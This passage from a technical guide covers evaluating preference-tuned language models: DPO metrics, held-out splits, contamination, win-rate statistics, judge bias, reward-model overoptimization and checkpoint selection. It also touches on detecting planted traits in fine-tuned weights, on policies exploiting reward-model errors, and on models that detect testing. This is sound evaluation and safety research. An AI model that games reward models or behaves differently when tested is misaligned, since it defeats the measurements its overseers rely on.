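Testing the model still requires some idea of what to look for, a requirement Egan and colleagues try to remove. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and look for a change in the weights that is nearly identical every time. Roughly, they score each change by dividing its average size by its variance across datasets. A trait with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01 scores 100, while a coding skill with an average of 3 and a variance of 1 scores only 3. On a 7-billion-parameter model with planted animal preferences, this recovered the traits without any labels,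 and removing the change suppressed them with almost no loss in task performance. Because the method always returns a candidate change, even when there is no trait to find, a person still has to amplify that change, read what the model then writes and decide whether it is a fault.

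## Measuring preference on held-out data

Careful data work doesn't guarantee a better model, so a team keeps some prompts and preference pairs out of training and tests the model on this held-out set. Choosing a metric is hard because four different numbers could each be taken as a measure of how well the model matches people's preferences.

### Four measures that are easy to confuse

| Measure | Whose answers | What the team counts |
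| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-model accuracy | existing pairs | how often the reward model scores the chosen answer higher |
| Ranking accuracy | existing pairs | how often the tuned model gives the chosen answer the higher probability |
| Reward of fresh answers | new ones from the tuned model | their average reward-model score |
| Win rate | new ones from the tuned model and a fixed opponent | how often a judge prefers the tuned model's, with ties as half |

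The first two test how well a network sorts existing text. The other two require the tuned model to write, as it will for users.

The "reward accuracy" that DPO training software usually logs can also mislead. It is the share of pairs where the chosen answer has gained more log-probability, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from ranking accuracy, the share of pairs where the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −45, and tuning moves them to −48 and −46. The chosen answer has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 1, so the pair counts as a success in reward accuracy. But the model is still e² (about 7.4) times as likely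 to write the rejected answer as the chosen one.

Chen and colleagues prove that such a pair flips only when its DPO loss falls to −log σ(βc), where c is the reference model's log-ratio in favour of the rejected answer. Here c is 5 and β is 0.1, so the loss has to fall from its current 0.554 to 0.474. If c were 30, it would have to fall to 0.049. In one of their runs, DPO had flipped fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked training pairs when validation loss was lowest. Well-known tuned models of the time ranked under 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets. Length explains some of this, since longer answers tend to have lower total probabilities and people often prefer them. On one dataset, Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% of pairs correctly, or 54% after a correction for length.

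If the team scores fresh answers with the same reward model it trained against, the average reward can rise because the language model exploits that reward model's mistakes. A second reward model trained on different data is a better check. The team also has to compare averages on the same prompts.

### How ranking accuracy can rise while answers get worse

Take one prompt and one held-out pair. Real answers have far smaller probabilities than these, but the arithmetic works the same way.

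| What the model might write | Before tuning | After tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chosen answer | 1% | 0.5% |
| The rejected answer | 2% | 0.1% |
| Some other sensible answer | 90% | 60% |
| Something garbled | 7% | 39.4% |

The model ranked the pair wrongly before tuning and now ranks it correctly, and the DPO loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.585. But it now writes garbled text 39% of the time. If a judge prefers any sensible answer to any garbled one and calls everything else a tie, the tuned model's win rate against the previous version is 34%. Neither the loss nor the ranking accuracy depends on the last two rows.

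Chen and colleagues saw a milder version of this in a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in DPO, but as the weights moved further from the reference model, win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. Test loss was also still falling, so an ordinary check for overfitting would have missed the drop in win rate. They measured win rate on 500 training prompts with a GPT-4 judge, and results on unfamiliar prompts would probably have been no better.

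The loss can rank models wrongly even when it is computed on fresh answers. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs two models and computes an online DPO loss for each, using answers from the right distribution. The model with the lower (better) loss, 0.51, wins 54% of comparisons with the original model, while the one with a loss of 0.78 wins 67%. I'd treat the win rate as the result and use the other measures, which take less work, to find out why it changed.

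### Why a random split of pairs leaks

If a dataset has six pairs per prompt and a team holds out a random 10% of all pairs, the chance that a held-out pair shares its prompt with no training pair is 1 in 100,000. If the training set includes "A beats B" and "B beats C", a reward model can correctly rank A above C in the test by memorizing those three answers.

A team should assign each prompt, with all its responses, to either the training set or the held-out set. All turns of a conversation should stay in the same set, and so should near-duplicate prompts, which the team can group using embeddings.

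Splitting by prompt still leaves subtler leaks. On the Olmo 3 pairs whose chosen answers all came from one large model, a reward model could score very well on unseen prompts by recognising that model's style. Holding out a whole source whose answers came from other writers would expose this. Holding out some labellers exposes a reward model that has learned personal taste. If one prolific labeller always picks the longer answer, the reward model can learn that habit and score well on the labeller's other pairs. If a model did the labelling, the equivalent is to test against labels from people or a different judge.

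For a live product, it is most important to split held-out data by time. A random split across past months would not have shown how badly Meta's reward models did on the following month's comparisons, and a team needs to know that before using a reward model.

Holding out 10% of prompts, 10% of labellers and the latest 10% of the data by date leaves about 73% for training if the three splits are independent. A team might reasonably use the prompt split every day and save the other two for decisions between tuning rounds.

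### Tülu 3's unseen tests, and what followed

*Tülu 3* set a good standard for held-out evaluation in 2024. Lambert and colleagues picked a development group and an unseen group of benchmarks. The two covered mostly the same skills, but the unseen group had no safety test. They used the development group to choose data, methods and settings, and did not look at scores on the unseen group while developing the models. They also designed the unseen tests' prompts separately, to look more like what users write.

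| Skill (8B model) | Development test, SFT to final | Unseen test, SFT to final |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | MMLU, 65.9 to 68.2 | GPQA, 31.9 to 35.7 |
| Reasoning | BigBenchHard, 67.9 to 66.0 | AGIEval, 56.2 to 59.3 |
| Maths | MATH, 31.5 to 43.7 | DeepMind Mathematics, 32.3 to 35.4 |
| Coding | HumanEval, 86.2 to 83.9 | BigCodeBench, 11.5 to 7.4 |
| Following instructions | IFEval, 72.8 to 82.4 | IFEval-OOD, 17.6 to 24.3 |

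The levels aren't comparable, because the unseen tests are often harder, but the changes are informative. Maths gained 12.2 points on the development test and 3.1 on the unseen one. The team attributes this gap mainly to the models having learned to write in LaTeX, as MATH requires, and doing so where it interfered with their reasoning and with the program that extracted answers. On unseen coding problems, later stages raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score from 12.2 to 21.6 but lowered the smaller model's, so the report's statement that they kept improving coding is true only of the larger one. The test has only 148 problems, and the smaller model's drop amounts to six.

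To keep test questions out of training, the team looked for eight-token runs that appear in both a test question and a training prompt. Every token of the question that lies in such a run counts as matched, and the two overlap if that one prompt matches more than half of the question's tokens. For example, if a 40-token maths problem has numbers at positions 12 and 30, a copy with different numbers still shares runs of 11, 17 and 10 tokens, so 38 of the 40 match. The check can miss a paraphrase, which may share no eight-token run with the original.

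The team counted a training dataset as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of any benchmark. If the benchmark was unseen, the team dropped the dataset. For a development benchmark, the team dropped the dataset unless the model needed it, in which case they removed only the matching items, which made up 11.3% of one maths dataset.

Removing overlapping text can't stop a team from training toward a test. The *Tülu 3* SFT data included about 30,000 synthetic instructions covering the 25 kinds of constraint in IFEval, such as a required number of paragraphs. When the team left out this and its other synthetic persona data, the IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6, but the score on IFEval-OOD, an unseen test with other constraints, barely changed, going from 17.6 to 18.0. The model had learned IFEval's constraints but very little about constraints in general, which the team could not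 have seen from IFEval alone.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), from the same institute, urges all developers to keep some tests unseen and declare which ones. *Olmo 3* holds out four of its 43 base-model tests, which the team did not run before release, and one test for long documents. GPQA and AGIEval, unseen in *Tülu 3*, are now in the main chat suite. Good tests normally move into regular use like this, so developers have to keep finding new ones to hold out.

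*Olmo 3* also measures the effect of contamination by comparing two matching runs of a late stage of base training, one on the original data and one on data with every part of every benchmark removed. The removed material included over 60,000 training examples for one reading test. Scores on several tests were substantially lower with the cleaned data, though this may overstate the effect of contamination because the cleaning also removed legitimate practice questions. Other scores hardly changed, and the score rose on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that had leaked completely. The leaked copies seem to have lowered the score because their format differed from the test's.

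Lambert and colleagues also tried using embeddings to catch paraphrases, but found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a question on the same topic. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) applies embeddings to all of Olmo 3's instruction-tuning data, including 260,000 preference pairs.

### How many prompts a win rate needs

Suppose a candidate wins 53% of comparisons on 1,000 prompts, with no ties. The standard error is the square root of 0.53 × 0.47 / 1,000, or 1.58 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 53%, from about 49.9% to 56.1%. Because the interval includes 50%, the candidate may be no better than its opponent.

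The number of prompts needed to detect a true win rate p, with a two-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of success, is about

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

| True win rate | Prompts needed |
| --- | --- |
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 53% | 2,200 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many prompts. If 1,000 prompts are split equally among ten languages, each language has only 100, so its confidence interval extends nearly ten points on either side.

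Ties narrow the interval. If the 53% consists of 33% wins, 40% ties and 27% losses, the standard error falls to 1.22 points and the interval runs from 50.6% to 55.4%, which excludes 50%. Teams that publish only the win rate leave out the breakdown needed to calculate this narrower interval.

Repeated comparisons on the same prompt add less precision than comparisons on new prompts. With four comparisons on each of 250 prompts, and a correlation of 0.5 between results on the same prompt, the variance is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times what 1,000 separate prompts would give. The test is therefore only as precise as one with 400 separate prompts.

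Repeats still help with another kind of noise, which arises because a model that samples its answers gets a different score each time. Over three runs of 14 models, *Olmo 3* found an average standard deviation of 1.24 points on AlpacaEval and 1.48 on GPQA, but only 0.22 on MMLU. The difference between two single AlpacaEval runs therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.75 points, so a two-point gain is weak evidence of improvement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says the Olmo team ran a noisy coding test that took little compute ten times per model to get a steadier score. It also says that batch size and the way the software splits a model across GPUs can shift scores. Evaluation took 10% to 20% of the compute while the team developed its 7-billion-parameter recipe, so repeats can add significantly to the compute needed.

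Using the same opponent in every round lets a team compare rounds, but gains become harder to detect as the models improve. Under Bradley-Terry, a gain of 0.2 points in quality raises the win rate from 50% to 55% against an equal opponent. Against an opponent 3 points behind, it raises the win rate from 95.3% to 96.1%, a difference too small to detect with 1,000 prompts. The team then needs a stronger opponent, and should run both opponents for one round so that it can compare old results with new ones.

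### Correcting the judge

All these intervals account only for random error. Adding prompts does not correct a judge that always errs in the same direction, and model judges have three well-known biases of this kind.

Judges tend to prefer longer answers. To correct for this, AlpacaEval 2 reports a length-controlled win rate. It fits a statistical model to the judge's verdicts, with the difference in length as one of the predictors, then uses that model to estimate what the win rate would be if the difference were zero. If the log-odds of winning are 0.5 times the length difference and the candidate's answers are one unit longer, its raw win rate is 62% and its length-controlled win rate is 50%. The correction can be unfair, since some questions deserve a long answer.

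Judges may also favour an answer because it comes first, or because it comes second. Suppose two equally good models each give the clearly better answer on 30% of prompts, and the judge picks the first answer on the remaining 40%. A candidate whose answer always comes first then wins 70% of comparisons. Randomising the order brings its win rate back to 50% on average. Judging every pair in both orders takes twice as many judgements, but the team can then count contradictory verdicts as ties and use their frequency to gauge how strong the bias is.

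A judge model's bias toward its own outputs, or those of closely related models, is harder to remove. Using a judge from a different model family than the candidate helps, provided it didn't also label the training pairs. If it did, the win rate partly measures how well the candidate has learned that judge's preferences.

For HREF, one of the unseen tests in *Tülu 3*, Lambert and colleagues collected four human judgements on each pair of answers from 16 models and compared possible judges with the majority. Llama 3.1 70B did best overall, but for open questions and fact checking, a simple measure of similarity to a human-written answer agreed with people more often. In seven of the other nine categories, the judge did better when it could see the human answer. The final combination of methods agreed with people 69.4% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 67% of the time.

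That is about as good as human labels allow, but the judge could still be biased toward some models. The judge and the fixed opponent, Llama 3.1 405B, come from one family, and Tülu 3 builds on the same base models. A small bias toward one of them might not show up in the overall agreement rate.

A judge's random mistakes shrink the measured difference between models, just as labellers' mistakes do. If the judge picks the better answer 70% of the time, a true win rate of 60% is measured as 54%, and detecting the difference takes about 1,200 prompts instead of 190. A more accurate judge may be cheaper than a larger test.

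### Whether reward-model accuracy predicts the tuned model

Measuring win rates takes a lot of compute because the team has to train a model first. It would be much easier to pick the reward model with the highest accuracy on held-out pairs and assume that it will produce the best tuned model.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models more thoroughly than earlier benchmarks did. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, maths and safety. In most areas the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users. Earlier benchmarks mostly borrowed prompts from the tests that developers also run on finished models, so the two sets of scores could agree just because the prompts overlapped.

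The first test used best-of-N sampling. A Tülu 3 SFT model wrote 16 answers to each question, and each of 113 reward models picked one. The reward models' benchmark accuracy correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. *RM-Bench* (2024) had found a similar relationship in code and maths.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Malik and colleagues trained the same SFT model by PPO with 17 of the reward models. The SFT model averaged 54.1 over nine tests, and DPO on the same preference data raised this to 60.3. PPO with poor reward models did worse, but with reward models that suited the model being trained and scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark, the results were all close to DPO's, and higher reward model accuracy brought almost no further gain.

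Some of the most accurate reward models gave poor results when used to train other models. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model family than the model being trained, or had learned from a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the reward model. Rufus-Air still improved with a ready-made reward model, so this isn't a fixed rule.

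For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from several runs, which may make the weaker reward models look better than they are. A reward model that improves the language model at first but ruins it later would be judged only on the best checkpoint.

The evidence is weaker still for individual tastes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranks reward models by their scores on its test and by downstream results, and finds a Spearman correlation between the two rankings of 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. The correlations for two older benchmarks are at most 0.14. The published coefficients are all odd multiples of 1/35, as they would be for a ranking of only six reward models. With so few models, even 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

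A team can use held-out accuracy to discard bad reward models, but to choose among good ones, it still has to tune a model with each and compare the tuned models' outputs.

### How a held-out set wears out

Top reward models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Harder questions explain much of the drop. But scores on the two tests also agreed less for other developers' reward models than for Malik and colleagues' own, and they suspect that those developers had been tuning toward the first test. Developers can do this without training on the test, by repeatedly making decisions based on its results.

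A small simulation shows how quickly reusing held-out data can inflate measured accuracy. Suppose a team has 1,000 held-out pairs and 100 rules for predicting the winner, none better than chance. On those pairs, each rule scores slightly above or below 50% by luck. The team keeps the rules that score above 50%, reverses those that score below, and predicts each winner by a majority vote of all 100. The vote gets about 60% of the held-out pairs right, but only 50% of new ones. The team learned just one bit about each rule, whether it scored above or below 50%, but the final predictor depends on all 100 bits. This bias differs from that of picking the best of many finished checkpoints, which the next section covers, because each held-out result shapes what the team builds.

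Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a way to slow the wear. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the held-out set:

1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy, which has to lie between 0 and 1 for each example.
2. The algorithm computes the average on the training set and on the held-out set.
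3. If the two are within a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the averages are close.
4. If they are further apart, it returns the held-out average with random noise added.

With a threshold of four points, if a model scores 71% in training and 69% on the held-out set, the analyst gets back 71%. If it scores 80% and 70%, the analyst might get back 70.8%. Only the fourth step uses up much of the held-out set, so the number of safe queries can grow exponentially with the set's size, as long as the analyst doesn't overfit too often. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) gives later error bounds for a team that caps the number of answers from the fourth step.

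The method suits win rates well, since each prompt yields 0, 0.5 or 1. A large set of everyday test prompts can replace the training set. However, the guarantee assumes that all the prompts come from one fixed distribution, and Meta's monthly results show how quickly that assumption fails in a live product.

A simpler remedy is to report only pass or fail. Dwork and colleagues show that if earlier answers contain k bits of information, the chance of a misleading result grows by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. With 2,000 fresh prompts, the chance that a measured win rate is at least five points too high is at most about 1 in 22,000. After ten pass-or-fail answers, the bound rises to 1 in 22. If at most one of the ten was a fail, only 11 sequences of answers are possible, and the bound is 1 in 2,000. These are worst-case bounds, but they show why a team should fix problems on its everyday prompts first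 and consult the protected set when it expects to pass.

A sealed set, like the unseen group in *Tülu 3*, is the strictest kind of held-out data because the team opens it only once, at the end. It gives the cleanest result but can't guide development. After a disappointing score, the team will want to change something, and once they do, the set becomes a development test. Sealing also doesn't address models that can detect when they are being tested.

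Rotation replaces the prompts every round. It requires new judgements, and results can't be compared with earlier rounds unless the team also runs the previous model on the new prompts. I think it is the best default for a company with live traffic, because preference data goes out of date within weeks anyway and the traffic supplies new prompts. Good test cases for rare and serious failures take experts a long time to write, so a company can't replace them every month. For those cases, sealing and pass-or-fail answers are worth the effort.

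## Choosing which checkpoint to keep

The last checkpoint of a training run is not necessarily the best, because the run ends when the data or compute budget runs out. The Rufus-Air team, for example, kept a checkpoint from about halfway through its SFT stage. In preference tuning, later checkpoints can be worse than earlier ones. Training raises a proxy for what people want, such as a reward model's score, and past some point a higher score no longer means better answers. Training beyond that point is called overoptimization.

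### The overoptimization curves

To find that point directly, a team would need people to judge answers from many checkpoints, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of the human judges. The experiments date from the GPT-3 era, but researchers still copy the design.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, a tenth of which were held out. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on the rest and served as proxies. The study then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked the gold score throughout.

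With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple curves fit the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Roughly, a is how fast optimisation helps at first and b is how fast the damage builds up. For best-of-n, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 when picking from 1,000 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, where KL is about 10. The second curve can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

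Here are both curves with invented constants.

| KL | d | Best-of-n gold score (a = 1, b = 0.25) | Reinforcement learning gold score (a = 1, b = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 (needs n of about 24 million) | 1.23 |
| 36 | 6 | out of reach | 0.62 |

The best stopping point is d = a/2b for best-of-n, which here means a KL of 4, and d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning, which here means a KL of about 7.4. The proxy score keeps rising roughly in line with d, so a team that looked only at the proxy would always keep the last checkpoint.

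Gao and colleagues suggest two causes. First, reward-model scores contain noise, so part of any apparent gain is luck, which lowers a below the slope of the proxy score. Second, the optimised model drifts away from the kind of answers the reward model was trained on, which makes the scores less meaningful. They think this drift explains most of b, and therefore the decline.

Larger proxies had a smaller b. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner without improving it at any given KL, much like stopping early. The team warns that this result may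 depend on their settings.

They also worked out what repeated tuning should do. If a team splits the distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the predicted gold score is

d(a − b × log d + b × log k)

With the constants in the table, one run to d = 4 scores 1.23, while two rounds of d = 2 score a total of 2.61. This is a strong argument for collecting new comparisons between rounds, but the result was derived without being tested. It assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, and it must fail once the rounds become very short.

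The experiment's main weakness is that it uses a gold model instead of people to judge the answers. If annotators prefer answers that only look right, or if the gold model and the proxy make the same mistakes, these curves show none of the resulting damage.

### The same hump in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its results rise and fall in the same way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tuned models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. IPO's squared loss pushes the margin between the two answers towards a fixed value, while SLiC's loss drops to zero once the margin is large enough. They tried seven values of β, the setting that controls how far the model may drift, for each method, and GPT-4 judged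 the results against the summaries in the dataset.

As the models moved further from the reference model, win rate rose and then fell. In most of the loosely constrained runs, the best checkpoint came within the first quarter of an epoch (one pass through the data), so a full pass was too much. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest hardly declined at all under IPO. The curve proposed in 2022 for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in the square root of KL fitted about as well, so these results can't establish which formula is right.

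Win rate also improved at first as the chosen answers became less likely, and dropped only after their probability had fallen a lot. So a team shouldn't reject a checkpoint just because the chosen answers have become less likely.

### How the safe distance grows with the data

The 2022 experiment varied the number of comparisons but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove that the achievable gain in true reward is at most about

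σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

where σ is the spread of true quality among answers and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They also construct a case that comes within a constant factor of this limit.

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If p is 1, log(pM) is 8.0 with 3,000 comparisons and 12.6 with 300,000. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by only 25% and justifies 4.6 more units of KL. Allowing more drift than that doesn't raise the ceiling further, and it gives the policy more opportunity to exploit the reward model's mistakes. So the right stopping point should come only slightly later as the preference data grows.

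To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. With the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, a negligible difference, while M itself explained only 57.1%. The square root fit better for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise. With either log M or its square root, the returns to more data diminish very quickly.

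The experiments selected or reweighted answers that one fixed model had already written, and did not train any language models against these proxies. The result therefore still needs a test with real training and human preferences. The peak in each case is the peak of the gold score, which a company can't see, so it has to find its own stopping point by measuring checkpoints.

### Five rules, five checkpoints

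Suppose a DPO run has saved these checkpoints. The model passed 71% of the coding tests before tuning, and each checkpoint's win rate is measured against that earlier model.

| Step | Validation loss | Ranking accuracy | Win rate | Coding tests passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 0.66 | 58% | 53% | 71% |
| 400 | 0.62 | 60% | 57% | 70% |
| 600 | 0.59 | 62% | 60% | 66% |
| 800 | 0.57 | 64% | 58% | 62% |
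| 1,000 | 0.58 | 65% | 54% | 60% |

Five reasonable rules lead to five different choices.

| Rule | Step kept |
| --- | --- |
| Lowest validation loss | 800 |
| Highest ranking accuracy | 1,000 |
| Highest win rate | 600 |
| Highest average of win rate and coding score | 400 |
| Highest win rate with no drop in coding | 200 |

Validation loss and ranking accuracy take the least compute to measure but are the least reliable. In the summarisation experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that neither the loss nor the share of pairs with a positive DPO margin was strongly related to win rate. Under IPO there was a weak link, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The link disappeared among models of the same size, and checkpoints from a single run are always the same size.

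Win rate measures what the team wants on the evaluation prompts, but it won't show if the model has become worse at something those prompts don't cover.

A weighted score can include other skills, but someone has to choose the weights. In the example, step 400 scores highest with equal weights, while step 600 scores highest with any weight above 57% on win rate. Even with equal weights, a test on which checkpoints differ by 20 points will affect the ranking more than one on which they differ by two. A large enough gain on one test can also offset any loss on another, which is a problem if the loss is in safety.

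Setting a minimum level for each important skill prevents that kind of trade, as the next section explains. The choice then depends on where the team sets the minimum. If it accepts a one-point drop in coding, it keeps step 400 instead of step 200. For a product that people already rely on, the best default still seems to be to set minimum levels for whatever the team isn't willing to lose, then use win rate to choose among the remaining checkpoints. This recommendation is based on how the rules work, without an experiment that compares them.

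### Two selection procedures in detail

In their work on valuing data sources, Tamine and colleagues tuned four small models on up to nine sources in sequence and chose a checkpoint after each source. They first put aside 10% of all examples for the final evaluation. Of the rest, 75% went into training and 25% into choosing checkpoints. Their rule has three steps:

1. For each held-out pair, compute how much the average log-probability per token has changed for each answer since the stage began.
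2. Count the pair as a success if the chosen answer has gained more than the rejected one, and keep the checkpoint with the most successes.
3. Break ties by the improvement in ranking accuracy, then by the average size of the difference.

Averaging per token can change whether a pair counts as a success or a failure. If a chosen answer of 200 tokens gains 10 in total log-probability and a rejected answer of 50 tokens gains 5, the chosen answer has gained more overall. But it has gained only 0.05 per token, while the rejected answer has gained 0.10, so the pair counts as a failure. Without averaging, long answers would influence the choice of checkpoint more than short ones.

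The selected checkpoint becomes both the starting point and the reference model for the next source, so each choice matters more than it would in a single run. Yet the team bases it only on held-out pairs from the current source. If training on the sixth source undid what the model had learned from the second, this measure wouldn't show it. The measure is also close to the one that barely tracked win rate in the summarisation experiments. It suits this study of how probabilities change better than it would suit a chat product.

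Checkpoints are also hard to compare when the scoring changes during the run. In *From Weak Task Specifications to Scientific Extraction Agents*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that turns chemistry papers into structured records. Their checkpoints were saved prompts and record formats instead of model weights, but the selection problem is the same. After each round of improvement, a model judge could add criteria for recurring errors to its scoring rubric. If the score fell from 80 in the first round to 78 in the fifth, the agent might have got worse, or the rubric might only have got stricter.

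So they froze the rubric after the last round and used it to rescore every saved checkpoint on held-out papers. On 50 other papers, the checkpoints they selected this way beat the final ones by 2.07 points on one expert-designed rubric and 3.28 on another. However, they based each selection on only two papers and published no margin of error for these gains. Another gain in the same study, of 2.35 points, had a 95% interval of 0.13 to 4.85.

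Preference tuning has the same problem whenever a team retrains its reward model or switches judges partway through. Rescoring old checkpoints takes some compute, but the team only has to rescore those still in contention.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose a run produces 20 checkpoints that are all exactly as good as the previous model. The team measures each one's win rate against that model on about 1,000 prompts, which gives a standard error of 1.6 points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate will score about 53% by chance when its true win rate is 50%.

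| Equally good checkpoints | Average overstatement of the best one |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.9 points |
| 5 | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 2.5 points |
| 20 | 3.0 points |
| 50 | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points |

The usual confidence interval doesn't protect against this. If the errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the 20 checkpoints will have a 95% interval entirely above 50%.

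In practice the errors are correlated, because the team tests every checkpoint on the same prompts. Prompts that happen to suit one checkpoint probably suit its neighbours too, and an error shared equally by all the checkpoints doesn't change their ranking. With a correlation of 0.75, the overstatement for 20 checkpoints halves to 1.5 points. Neighbouring checkpoints also tend to be similar in quality, so a single high score between two ordinary ones is probably noise, and it makes sense to smooth the scores over several steps before choosing.

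Real checkpoints do differ, so choosing is still worthwhile. Suppose their true win rates have a standard deviation of one point. With independent errors, the best of 20 will appear to be 3.5 points above the average checkpoint but will really be 1.0 point above it. The fraction of the apparent gain that is real equals the variance in true quality divided by the total variance, here 1/3.56. Gao and colleagues use the same formula for the effect of noise in a reward model, and choosing a checkpoint by a noisy score is a mild form of optimisation against a proxy. With four times as many prompts, the winner would appear to be 2.4 points above average and would really be 1.5 points above it, so more prompts improve the choice as well as the estimate.

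To remove the overstatement, the team tests the chosen checkpoint on 1,000 new prompts that were not used in the selection. The new result has the same standard error of 1.6 points but is no longer biased upward. The bias returns if the team then tests the second- and third-best checkpoints on the same prompts and keeps whichever of the three scores highest.

### Twenty-seven private variants

The best-documented case of this bias comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores, and a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

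In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these contests. They found that some developers had tested many unreleased models there under false names and then published a score only for the one they released. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

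*The Leaderboard Illusion* shows how much Chatbot Arena scores can differ by chance. The same model, submitted twice under different names, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between the two copies. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper also simulates the advantage of testing many variants, but it reports the gain inconsistently, as about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from 10 in another.

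The leaderboard's operator, Arena, disputed much of this. It replied that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It pointed out that the spread of model quality in the simulation was arbitrary. It estimated the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this shrinks toward zero as new votes come in. It also noted that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap.

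The operator has the better case about the size of the inflation. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal models would score about 14 points too high, which is close to the operator's figure. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is also only about one standard error of the difference. But this doesn't refute Singh and colleagues, who argued that noise of this size can move a model past four competitors if its developer can pick the luckier score.

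Votes cast after release serve as a fresh test set. Arena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. If Arena pools these with the earlier votes, an 11-point bias in a score based on 3,000 earlier votes would fall only to about 7 points. Ranking released models on post-release votes alone would remove the bias.

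It wouldn't settle the other complaint, from Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, that the operator's first reply ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and quietly drop the losers. Even if the scores had no noise, a developer that picks the best of 27 variants by Arena votes gets the one Arena's voters like most, and other users may want something different. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing the score of every submitted variant and capping how many each developer can test at once, for example at three. A company can apply the first recommendation internally by recording how many checkpoints it compared before choosing one, because readers need that number to judge how much to discount the winning score.

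### Averaging checkpoints instead of choosing one

A team can also average the weights of several checkpoints to get one model that takes no more compute to run than any of them. Meta did this in each round of tuning Llama 3.

A model with a single weight x is enough to show why averaging checkpoints can help. Suppose its error is (x − 1)² on coding and (x + 1)² on writing. A checkpoint at x = 1 has no error on coding and an error of 4 on writing, and a checkpoint at x = −1 has the reverse. Their average, at x = 0, has an error of 1 on each, so its total error is 2 instead of 4. This works because the error curves are bowl-shaped, so the last step toward zero error on one skill reduces that error only a little and increases the other much more.

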